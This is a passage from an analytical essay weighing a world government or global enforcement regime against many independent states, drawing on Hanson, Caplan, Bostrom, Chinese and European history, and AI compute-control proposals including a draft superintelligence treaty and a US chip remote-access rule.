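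Until 2013, local officials who introduced more new policies were more likely to win promotion. The central government then tightened its control. That advantage disappeared, and officials now improved their prospects by carrying out central orders quickly and thoroughly. Local governments became twice as likely to repeat central directives word for word, and some provinces with little wind built wind farms because the central government wanted them. Luo and colleagues estimate that the economic costs of centralisation were more than four times its benefits, and that industrial policies poorly suited to local conditions cost ¥400 billion in lost output.

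The number of new formal trials peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. So a single state can experiment, but its local governments may stop when the central government no longer rewards them for it. A world government might be able to change the rewards for officials in every country, which nobody could do in 2013.

### Hanson's argument that world government would rot

A system that stops learning might also lose its ability to change. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that some systems keep improving while others grow rigid, decay and die, and that a world government might do the latter.

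Large computer programs are his clearest example. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. A change in one place then causes problems in others, so changes take more work and programmers make fewer of them. Reorganising the program can make it more flexible for a time, but people eventually abandon almost every large system and write a new one.

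Hanson thinks legal systems become tangled in a similar way. The emperor Justinian had the Roman legal code simplified, and Napoleon later adapted it and spread it across Europe. Hanson also says that older firms grow more slowly, that empires rise and fall, and that industries dominated by a few firms innovate much less, while those with many different firms keep innovating. Life on Earth also keeps adapting, although individual organisms die. He leaves open which kind of system a world government would resemble, and asks whether keeping it very simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

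Some of these analogies are weaker than they look. Hanson notes that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age. Old firms may grow more slowly only because they have already found most of their customers. The two studies he cites on concentrated industries both concern an inverted U, in which innovation is greatest at a moderate level of competition. If governments followed this pattern, a world with one government would do badly, but a world with 200 wouldn't necessarily do better than a world with 20.

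Software and law are better comparisons, because governments are also largely made of rules that depend on other rules. Justinian simplified Roman law without a rival forcing him to, but a world government would have no working alternative elsewhere to adopt. A bank whose software is failing can buy a program that other banks already use, and a country with a poor commercial code can borrow a neighbour's.

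The evidence on empires has improved since Hanson first made the argument, and he has added a study of ageing states to his essay. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) examined how long premodern states lasted. It covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, and some states survived for millennia. By comparison, a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years.

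The first two centuries fit Hanson's argument, but the levelling off doesn't, since a system that keeps rotting should continue to weaken. The University of Exeter reports that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, although they had to reinvent themselves. The study measured when states ended, and a state can stagnate for a long time before then.

These states also can't show what happens without competitors, because they generally had neighbours. They still became more fragile as they aged, so outside competition evidently didn't prevent this. It may have helped by providing a successor when a state failed. A world government could become fragile in the same way, but there would be no outside state to replace it. A failing world government might also last longer, because no foreign army could conquer it.

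Life doesn't always get better when one society replaces another, because competition can force societies to copy what wins, whether or not they judge it to be better. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the spread of farming as an example. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease, but farming could feed more people on the same amount of land, so farming societies tended to win fights over land. Most people would probably not have chosen this outcome. Assadi counts a world government among the few arrangements that could prevent similar outcomes in future, because it could ban practices that help a society win but that hardly anyone wants.

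Hanson also claims that variety is already shrinking without a world government. He thinks officials and experts now form an integrated global elite whose members are reluctant to depart far from its consensus on matters such as pandemics, finance, schools and nuclear power. In the calculation above, this would mean a higher correlation. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the lead of the best of 200 policies would fall from 1.9 standard deviations to 0.9, even if every country stayed independent.

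Hanson doesn't measure this convergence, and similar policies aren't always a sign of conformity. Nearly every country vaccinates children against measles because the vaccine works. Even when governments copy a policy that works, they leave less variety to compare later. A government that disagrees with the consensus can still act on its own view. Sweden kept its primary schools open in the spring of 2020 while most of Europe closed theirs, which let other countries compare the results. Under a world authority in charge of epidemics, Sweden might have needed permission to keep them open.

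In a later essay, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about almost the opposite of rot, a world government that is very good at achieving its goals of lasting as long as possible and pleasing its residents in the meantime. It might suppress every rival while its culture slowly declined towards extinction. A less competent government would at least be more likely to lose control.

### Divided Europe and unified China

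Europe and China provide the largest historical comparison between many governments and one. In a 1742 essay, David Hume wrote that nothing helps learning more than several neighbouring, independent states that trade and deal with one another. French thinkers had embraced Descartes's physics, but scholars in other countries exposed its weaknesses. The hardest tests of Newton's theory also came from abroad, and it passed them. In China, Hume thought, the authority of a teacher such as Confucius could spread easily throughout the empire, and nobody had the courage to resist accepted opinion.

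The economic historian Joel Mokyr developed a fuller version of this argument in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). Europe had many rulers, but its scholars formed one community that shared books and letters across borders, so new ideas could reach readers all over the continent, and no ruler could suppress them everywhere. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's later growth depended on nobody rebuilding the Roman Empire. On both accounts, European states tried different things and could easily learn how the others had fared.

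Rival states also protected some thinkers from their own rulers. After the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, a printer in Leiden published his last major book. Thomas Hobbes fled from England to Paris in 1640 and wrote *Leviathan* there, then returned to London when the book angered the French clergy and the English royalists in exile. John Locke escaped to the Netherlands in 1683 and went home after the revolution of 1688.

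But having several governments helps a dissident only if they disagree about whether to punish him. In 1553 Michael Servetus, a physician who denied the doctrine of the Trinity, escaped from a Catholic prison in France, but the Protestant authorities in Geneva burned him a few months later. Venice handed the philosopher Giordano Bruno over to the Inquisition, and he was burned in Rome in 1600.

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) offers an explanation for why Europe stayed divided and China did not. Europe had 37 states in the year 600 and 114 by 1300, whereas a single government ruled the Chinese heartland for 1,008 of the 1,800 years up to 1800. In their model, nomads from the northern steppe were such a severe threat to China that small states couldn't afford to defend themselves. Europe faced lesser threats from several directions, which suited separate states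 with forces close to each frontier.

Geography may have had the same effect. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) simulated how states would form across Eurasia. It found that either the shape of the land or a core of very productive farmland in northern China could by itself produce many states in Europe and one in China. These results help explain why Europe was divided, but they don't show that division made it rich.

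Ko and colleagues find that political division was expensive for Europe because its states had to fund their rivalry. In 1750 their people paid an average of 58 grams of silver each in tax a year, compared with 11.8 grams in China. Wars between settled states were also more common in Europe. In peacetime, lighter taxes and the absence of this rivalry helped China's population grow faster.

China's disasters, however, were larger. Five wars in China before 1750 killed more than 5 million people each, compared with two in Europe, though all such estimates are very uncertain. During the Mongol invasions, China's population fell by about a third, to 75 million. Europe had frequent wars, but they rarely brought down society across the whole continent. Ko and colleagues conjecture that repeated collapses cost China its early lead in technology, because skills and knowledge died with the people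 who had them. If they are right, Europe's advantage came partly from avoiding continent-wide collapse, apart from anything its states learned from one another.

A world authority would have no steppe nomads outside its borders, so it would escape the threat that Ko and colleagues consider most important. It might also keep the low taxes and the peace. But it could still collapse through civil war or its own mistakes, and no undamaged neighbour would be left to preserve what people knew. Defenders of a global authority can reply that war between separate states could now do the same damage. Europe's division led to wars fought with pikes and muskets, and a nuclear war would be far more destructive.

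Some cases fit the theory badly. Under the Song dynasty, from 960 to 1279, people in China invented movable type, used government paper money and fought with gunpowder weapons long before Europeans did. But the Song is not a clear case of progress under a single government, because it paid the neighbouring Liao empire to keep the peace from 1005 and lost northern China to the Jin in 1127. The theory is hard to refute if its supporters can count the Song as unified or as competitive depending on the result.

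Other divided regions stagnated. Western Europe itself had dozens of states during the centuries when China was ahead of it. Italy stayed divided until the nineteenth century but fell behind north-western Europe from the seventeenth, and India's many competing states in the eighteenth century did not start an industrial revolution. Mokyr's theory can explain some of these failures, because division helps little if ideas don't travel between states. But Europe and China also differed in family customs, law, access to coal and much else. With so few cases to compare, nobody can say how much of Europe's growth came from having many governments.

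### From many governments to one

Every empire, even a unified China, has had other countries to learn from. When China's leaders began to reform the economy in the late 1970s, Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore and saw what other systems had achieved.

In the best-of-n calculation, most of the loss comes from removing the last few independent governments. Going from 200 to ten would reduce the best policy's lead from 2.7 standard deviations to 1.5, and going from ten to one would reduce it to zero. Five independent governments would keep over 40 per cent of the benefit of 200. If policies today are correlated at 0.75, the world's governments are equivalent to only about seven independent ones, so a world authority whose members really chose their own policies might preserve most of the current learning.

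A global authority might even improve what governments learn from one another about subjects such as teaching methods or hospital management, by paying for trials that no country now has enough reason to run. A regime that only banned a few dangerous technologies would hardly affect such learning. Premise 3 is therefore true, but it gives only a weak reason to keep 200 sovereign states.

The premise gives a much stronger reason to keep some governments outside any single authority's control. No province could try out a different world constitution, and there would be no other world government to compare with the existing one, which is also a problem for yardstick competition. An authority is also unlikely to permit a trial that might show people how to do without it. The Soviet government of the 1970s let Georgia try new ways of managing farms but not competitive elections, so Soviet citizens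 who wanted to know how such elections worked had to look abroad.

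## How outside governments help to end misrule

Premise 4 is that outside jurisdictions help to end misrule. They can shelter a bad government's opponents, show its people a better example, or defeat it in war. They can also compete with it so strongly that it has to let its future leaders see how people live in other countries.

### Refuge for opponents and for dictators

In 1960 South Africa's government banned the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule. Oliver Tambo, one of its leaders, went abroad and ran it for thirty years, mostly from Zambia. By the mid-1960s the police had jailed most of the leaders who stayed, including Nelson Mandela, so the movement might not have survived without a foreign base. The government lifted the ban in 1990, and four years later the ANC won the first election open to all adults.

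South Africa retaliated against countries that sheltered the ANC. Its commandos raided the capital of Lesotho in 1982 and killed 42 people. In 1984 Mozambique agreed to stop letting the ANC operate from its territory if South Africa stopped backing rebels there.

Refuge also protects opponents who later rule badly. Ayatollah Khomeini spent more than 14 years in exile, mostly in Iraq and finally in France, before he took power in Iran in 1979. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) use Iran to show how one autocracy can replace another.

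A dictator who expects prison or death after losing power has good reason to hold on, so outsiders who want one to leave may also have to offer safe exile. In Geddes and colleagues' data on autocracies between 1946 and 2010, 69 per cent of dictators who ruled personally, without a strong party or army leadership to constrain them, faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Tunisia's Zine Ben Ali fled to Saudi Arabia in January 2011 after only weeks of protest. A world dictator would have no foreign country to flee to and might fight to the end.

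### A better example abroad

King Louis-Philippe of France abdicated on 24 February 1848. Within a month, crowds in Vienna and Berlin had forced their rulers to make concessions, although no French army had gone near either city. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) estimates that about 20 per cent of the regimes in its data broke down in 1848.

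Many of the gains of 1848 didn't last. The Prussian king took back control in December, which Djuve and colleagues classify as a self-coup. Geddes and colleagues cite the political scientist Kurt Weyland, who compared 1848 with the Arab Spring of 2011, when protest also spread quickly and mostly failed. When they wrote, two-thirds of the region's autocracies had survived, and of the four countries whose regimes had fallen, only Tunisia had become a democracy. Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021.

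A foreign example can also work slowly, by persuading people that life is better under another system. In the essay for the Cato Institute, Somin suggests that the move to democracy in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire Latin Americans in the 1980s and 1990s. That influence is hard to prove, because Latin America's military governments also faced a debt crisis in those years. But some dictators clearly fear foreign examples. North Korea, for example, severely punishes people for watching South Korean television dramas.

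### Defeat and pressure

Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, and his government killed at least tens of thousands of people. Several attempts to overthrow him from within failed. In 1978 his troops invaded northern Tanzania. The Tanzanian army, together with Ugandan exiles, fought its way to Kampala and ended his rule in April 1979.

Milton Obote, the president Amin had overthrown, returned from exile in Tanzania and regained power after a disputed election in 1980, and a civil war followed. Peic and Reiter find in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004* that civil wars become more likely when outsiders damage the state's ability to govern, or replace its institutions as well as its leader.

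Repressive rulers may be especially likely to start wars that ruin them. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how this could happen. Repression gives dictators more to lose if they fall from power, so they choose advisers for loyalty rather than competence, and nobody is left who can stop a terrible decision. The paper's examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Mao's Great Leap Forward, an economic campaign that caused a famine but didn't bring down the regime.

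Nuclear weapons now protect some tyrants from foreign armies. No country is likely to march on Pyongyang as Tanzania marched on Kampala.

Outsiders can also apply pressure without invading. Since the Cold War, several Western countries have suspended aid after coups against elected governments, according to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. Sometimes it is enough for a foreign power to stop helping a government. The political scientist Michael Miller studied 139 transitions to democracy and counts an autocratic power's withdrawal from countries it dominated among the shocks that often precede them, according to George Washington University's *Shock to the System* (2021).

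### Caplan's succession dilemma

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether totalitarianism, the worst kind of government, could one day last. Totalitarian governments, he says, try to remake human nature. They typically have an official ideology, a single party under one leader, police terror, and control of the economy, the army and the means of communication. More than 100 million civilians died under such governments in the twentieth century, though only a small fraction of the brutality was needed to keep the rulers in power.

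Hitler's government lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In extracts from the chapter published on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is naturally short-lived or the world was lucky.

He thinks the answer depends on succession. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last, so it would do best to shield future leaders from foreign ideas. But a country that cuts itself off falls behind its rivals in science and weapons. To keep up, it has to let some of its most capable people travel, read foreign books and deal with foreigners, and some of those people lose faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could isolate everyone.

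Alexander Yakovlev's career fits this account fairly well. In 1958 the Soviet Union, which wanted access to American science, agreed to exchange students with the United States. Yakovlev, a party official, spent a year at Columbia University under the agreement. He later served as ambassador to Canada for ten years, and in the 1980s he became a chief architect of Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. But his time abroad can't fully explain his views. Khrushchev's speech on Stalin's crimes had already shaken him in 1956, and after his year in New York he wrote books attacking the United States.

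Caplan argues on Econlib (2010) that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough" to keep power. He thinks Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have killed the active dissidents and gradually moved on to anyone who had ever visited the West.

Harrison argues in *Secret Leviathan* that secrecy made the Soviet regime more secure but, beyond a certain point, made the state less capable. A state with powerful rivals has to limit that loss of capability. A world government would have no such rivals, so it could accept much more inefficiency in return for safety from its own people.

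But successors might become milder even without foreign influence. A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* suggests that the most ruthless person wins the first struggle for power and then removes everyone nearly as ruthless, so the next leader is bound to be milder. Caplan largely agrees, writing that revolutions select for bloodthirsty believers, while stable regimes attract cautious opportunists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. If so, a world tyranny would probably soften too, though it might take half a century.

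North Korea fits neither explanation well. Its third ruler, Kim Jong Un, went to school in Switzerland, and the prosperous South is just across the border, yet the regime has softened little in more than 75 years. Caplan expects hereditary dictators to be the most willing to give up power peacefully, but the Kims have shown no sign of doing so.

New technology could also solve a regime's succession problem, with or without rivals. Somin, following Caplan, mentions longer lives for rulers and better screening of their successors. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds improved lie detection, which could help a regime exclude anyone who isn't a true believer.

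### How often the cause comes from outside

Djuve and colleagues recorded how more than 1,900 regimes ended between 1789 and 2016, and chose the most important cause for each. Foreign intervention and war between states each ended more regimes than popular uprisings. Military coups and changes guided by the rulers themselves each ended still more. Outside force is therefore a common cause, but regimes more often end from within.

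These figures measure premise 4 only roughly. In this data, a regime is a set of rules for choosing leaders, so the end of a decent government counts too. In Iran, for example, the CIA-backed coup of 1953 ended a period in which an elected prime minister had real power. The classification can also understate foreign influence. If a ruler liberalises after seeing a neighbour prosper, the change counts as guided from within, even if it would not have happened without the neighbour.

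In Geddes and colleagues' data, more than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Democracy followed less than one time in five when force ended the regime, whether through invasion, coup, uprising or insurgency, but nearly three-quarters of the time when an election or a change of rules by insiders ended it. The difference may partly reflect the kind of regime that has to be forced out. According to *Military Rule* (Geddes 2014), military strongmen are overthrown by invasion, uprising or insurgency more often than other dictators, and their rule rarely ends in democracy.

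*Shock to the System* (Miller 2021) finds that more than nine in ten transitions to democracy since 1800 followed either a major violent shock or an established ruling party's decision to democratise through elections, which it later won. This is compatible with the previous finding, because violence can come before many of the successful transitions even if most violence leads to nothing better.

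The domestic causes of autocrats' downfall have also changed. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* reports that the share of ousted autocrats who fell to mass revolt rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War, while the share who fell to coups dropped below 10 per cent. People can sometimes remove a tyrant without a foreign army, and a world tyrant might also be in danger of revolt.

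### Governments that keep tyrants in power

Foreign governments also support misrule. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both backed dictatorships for strategic reasons. Geddes and colleagues link the end of that support to the number of dominant-party dictatorships falling by about half. Military regimes also declined. Soviet troops crushed a Hungarian uprising in 1956 and reforms in Czechoslovakia in 1968, either of which might otherwise have ended misrule from within.

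A foreign enemy also gives a ruler an excuse for emergency powers. One reader of Caplan's 2005 extracts argued that a global federation would deprive would-be despots of this excuse, and that it would have police but no army for them to corrupt. Caplan can't easily dismiss the point, because he has argued that war is an effective way to justify repression at home.

But rulers can find enemies at home. Stalin blamed industrial failures on saboteurs. A world authority set up to prevent catastrophe would have an even better excuse to look for them, because anyone might be secretly building a weapon. As 80,000 Hours summarises Caplan's view, fascists and communists both taught that only great sacrifices could avert a grave danger to the world.

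Rivalry between governments also leads to war. According to Geddes, Wright and Frantz in *How Dictatorships Work*, all international wars since the First World War have involved dictatorships. A world without separate states would have no international wars, although it could still have civil wars.

### Somin's hundred years

Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of falling to dictatorship in any given year. Its chance of surviving a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37 per cent, so its chance of falling is 63 per cent. The essay mistakenly gives 37 per cent as the chance of falling, which makes Somin's case look weaker than it is. Somin also thinks the yearly risk could be well above 1 per cent, since much of the world is poor or has little experience of democracy. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of falling within a century would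 be 87 per cent.

The calculation doesn't cover what happens after a government goes bad. Suppose, as an illustration, that a government is always either decent or bad. A decent government has a yearly chance f of going bad, and a bad one has a yearly chance r of recovering. In the long run, there is misrule for a share f/(f + r) of the time. The table keeps f at 1 per cent and varies r.

| Yearly chance of recovery | Average length of a period of misrule | Share of time misruled |
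|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 years | 20% |
| 3% | 33 years | 25% |
| 2% | 50 years | 33% |
| 1% | 100 years | 50% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 67% |
| 0 | Permanent | 100% in the end |

Countries that fall into misrule equally often can spend very different shares of their time under it, because some recover faster than others. If outside help is what raises the chance of recovery from 0.5 to 4 per cent a year, losing that help would more than triple the share of time spent under misrule.

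A rate of 4 per cent is a little optimistic for real dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues compare two datasets in which the median unbroken period of autocracy is 23 years in one and 28 in the other, counting successive dictatorships as one period. If constant, the recovery rate would then be about 2.5 to 3 per cent a year. A drop from 4 to 0.5 per cent also assumes that seven out of eight recoveries depend on outsiders, far more than the evidence on how regimes end suggests. If half depended on them, the recovery rate would fall to 2 per cent and the share of time misruled would rise from 20 to 33 per cent. For a totalitarian regime with modern surveillance, 0.5 per cent may be closer to the truth, or even too high.

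### Ten governments instead of one

If ten states are each misruled 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all ten are misruled at once in about one year in ten million. There is therefore almost always a decent government somewhere, which can offer refuge, set an example or help to overthrow a tyrant. Having more states doesn't by itself reduce the amount of misrule, since on average two of the ten are still misruled.

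If the states always rise and fall together, all ten are misruled 20 per cent of the time, exactly as a single government would be. Real governments are somewhere in between. Djuve and colleagues find that only 1 to 5 per cent of regimes broke down in a typical year between 1880 and the First World War, but the share came close to its 1848 level just after each world war. This clustering suggests that a single cause can affect many countries at once. Misrule also spreads by force, as when the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on its neighbours after 1945.

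Even occasional waves of misrule make it much more likely that every state will be misruled at once. Suppose that one year in twenty falls in a worldwide wave of dictatorship, when each of ten states has an 80 per cent chance of being misruled. In other years the chance is about 17 per cent, so the average is still 20 per cent. All ten states would then be misruled about one year in 190, compared with one in ten million if each state's chance were always 20 per cent and independent of the others. The world came fairly close to universal misrule in 1942, when only about a dozen democracies were left.

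Separate governments may help even when all of them are bad. If each of ten tyrannies has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of recovering each year, the first recovery takes about 20 years on average, compared with 200 years for a single world tyranny with the same chance.

### Tyranny and catastrophe compared

Having many states also poses a continuing risk if it leaves the world exposed to the technologies that Bostrom fears. A 0.1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. The second figure matches Somin's because yearly risks accumulate in the same way whatever the danger.

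Suppose a global authority cut the yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.01 per cent. The risk over a century would fall by 8.5 percentage points, to about 1 per cent. Suppose also that the authority starts out decent, with a 1 per cent chance each year of going bad and, once bad, a 0.5 per cent chance each year of recovering. On average, it would misrule for about 32 of its first 100 years, compared with 20 for separate states that recover at 4 per cent a year. The lower risk would be worth the 12 extra years of misrule only if a catastrophe were at least as bad as about 140 years of worldwide misrule.

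Human extinction would easily be that bad, but an event that killed 15 per cent of the population, just enough to meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, might not be. In later centuries, the authority would be misruled about 67 per cent of the time, so the catastrophe would have to be as bad as roughly 550 years of misrule. All these inputs are invented, and changing any of them could reverse the result.

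Comparing a single global authority with separate governments would require estimating how much the authority would lower the risk of catastrophe, counting any disasters it might cause. It would also require estimating how likely the authority would be to become tyrannical and how quickly it could then recover without outside help. No country's history shows how quickly that would happen, because every tyranny so far has existed alongside other governments. People would also have to decide how much worse a permanent loss is than one later generations can repair.

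On Econlib, Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork, and nothing in the history of actual regimes could confirm it. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower. Somin puts the risk of global totalitarianism in the next century or two at "far less than 50 percent", but his estimate assumes that a world government already exists.

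Caplan concludes that unification might be a greater threat than the dangers it is meant to prevent, and that few problems in history proved as intolerable as they seemed at the time. His main examples are campaigns against poverty, which countries could often escape gradually through economic growth. People can't wait like that to see whether an engineered germ is as bad as it seems. 80,000 Hours takes his warning seriously but thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, and is unsure how to weigh the two dangers.

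Premise 4 is true of some of the worst governments in history, whose victims had little chance of removing them alone. It is too strong as a general rule about how misrule ends, because regimes more often end from within and outsiders have rescued many tyrants. The main reason to keep some governments independent is to guard against a tyranny that its own people can't end. The value of this safeguard depends on how likely such a tyranny is and how much independence adds to the risk of catastrophe, and nobody knows either.

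## What global enforcement would remove, and what it could leave

Premise 5, that effective global enforcement would remove the protections that come from having many governments, is hard to dispute for a single global authority. Whether it holds for a regime with a narrower job depends on what that regime has to stop and how it would do so.

### A country that refuses to watch its citizens

Bostrom's argument against havens assumes that one person could make a germ that kills billions. Suppose every country but one monitors its people closely enough to prevent this. The last country has a constitutional right to privacy, and its voters want to keep it. It may be the best-governed country in the world, but Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that the danger to everyone else is far greater. He thinks even one holdout would be unacceptable.

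If the assumption is true, the argument is hard to fault. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone releases the germ from that country, the whole world faces that risk, however careful the other governments are. Anyone who wanted to make the germ would also have a reason to move there. Bostrom notes that the rules for handling dangerous germs already have this weakness, because nobody coordinates them globally and people with bad intentions can look for countries where the rules are lax.

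The regime therefore has to end exit for the forbidden activity. Whether it has to end exit for anything else depends largely on what the activity requires. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so inspectors can guard the material and ignore almost everybody. If they close an illegal enrichment plant, where its engineers go next matters much less, because they can't build a bomb without the material. But if anyone could make the germ from ordinary laboratory supplies, there would be nothing scarce to guard. The enforcers would have to watch people and follow them across borders, and they could use the same system to follow dissidents.

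### Four regimes compared

The table compares four kinds of enforcement, assuming that each is used only for its stated purpose. "Outside comparison" is people's ability to judge their government against others, and "outside force" is other states' ability to defeat or pressure a bad government.

| Regime | Personal refuge | Capital mobility | Policy variety | Outside comparison | Outside force |
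|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of a few materials | Kept | Kept, except for the materials | Kept, except for the ban | Kept | Kept |
| Control of a scarce input | Mostly kept, but weaker for some specialists | Kept, except for the input | Lost in one field | Kept, except in that field | Kept, but less equal |
| Constant surveillance of everyone | Mostly lost | Kept in law, but no longer secret | Reduced, since no country can choose privacy | Weakened | Kept if states keep their armies |
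| General authority | Lost | Only between provinces | Only with permission | Only between provinces | Lost |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are the main examples of inspection limited to a few materials. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Governments have declared 97 chemical weapons factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. A company can't escape the chemical weapons ban by making nerve gas in another member country, but refugees can still cross borders and investors can still move money. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes countries' power to use force against each other somewhat less equal, since five recognised nuclear powers keep weapons that the other members have given up.

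Advanced AI chips are scarce because few companies can make them. A regime that controlled them could leave most people alone, but it would take away a country's freedom to choose its own policy on advanced AI. It might also have to track specialists who could find ways to build it with fewer chips. If armies come to depend on AI, whoever allocates the chips could decide which states can resist.

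Bostrom's imagined "High-tech Panopticon" would keep everyone under constant surveillance through a wearable device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". People could remove it only where other sensors could watch them. An officer who saw something suspicious could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output, and might save money overall by preventing ordinary crime. It would blur intimate images and could hide people's identities until they were needed for an investigation. Software and human overseers would watch the officers for abuse.

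Suppose each government runs this system for its own people and shares only warnings about weapons. A dissident who reaches another country might still be safe there, but her own government would see her contact a smuggler and pack a bag. Refuge would remain mainly for people who left before the system started or whose rulers let them go. Merchants would lose a protection that Montesquieu valued, the ability to move their wealth without leaving a trace. People could still read about life abroad, but Bostrom grants that they might become more guarded if they thought everything they said was on record. He also grants that the system could help despots protect themselves from rebellion.

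Even an honest system could imprison many innocent people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He expects that after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. On those figures, about 800,000 innocent people would be in prison.

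Bostrom considers milder versions, such as making only people on a list of suspects wear the device. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that nobody else could buy the machines that make it. If this worked, enforcers could guard the machines instead of watching everybody. But he warns that such measures protect against only some of the possible dangers.

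A government could also build the full system and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. He also argues that waiting could be worse, because a new danger might leave only hours or days to respond, and a system built in a panic may have fewer safeguards than one planned calmly.

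A general authority would take away the most choice, because no foreign states would be left. People could choose only among provinces, and only as long as the authority allowed it.

### AI proposals in late 2026

No global AI enforcement body exists. An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. A much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would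 stop anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely, which might take decades.

The draft bans training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and anything smaller would need no permission. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared facility within 120 days. At full speed, 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to perform 10²⁴, so somebody with a legal set of chips could break the ban only very slowly.

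Controlling the chips is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a task that takes 16 H100s now would take about five next year and less than one after three years. The coalition would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

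The draft therefore also restricts research into better chips and more efficient training, and bans teaching or publishing the most dangerous work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This would mean watching thousands of people rather than billions, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

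They also warn that once AI systems can do much of AI research, controls will have to cover the use of these systems as well as their training. In August 2025 they thought existing systems could not yet do this. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading companies, so the same plan would probably need more invasive monitoring.

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A country suspected of cheating would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, but the council would first have to approve the inspection, so either superpower could block one on its own territory. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence services to check on each other independently.

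If trade sanctions and other pressure fail, members may sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, including in countries that never joined. They may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for regime change, and they must stop once the danger is gone. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but the consensus rule would let either superpower veto a ruling against itself.

A government can withdraw from the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it first has to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making more. The ban on building superintelligence still applies after it leaves, and it can face attack if it tries.

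The draft would, however, give some individuals a new way out. It would require members to offer asylum to people who report violations, and to their families, and to help them travel safely. Scher and colleagues included this because the nuclear treaty does not protect informants from government retaliation. A scientist who exposes a secret laboratory needs another country to flee to, so this kind of enforcement works better if separate states survive.

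Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse powers to track researchers and centralise chips. They reply that, without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and one to ten people might gain unrivalled economic and military power. If so, rejecting global enforcement wouldn't preserve today's variety of governments, because whoever controlled the superintelligence could dominate them all.

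#### The American rule on remote use of chips

The United States has tried to close a haven without a global agreement. It already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips from data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies to advanced chips supplied anywhere in the world. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

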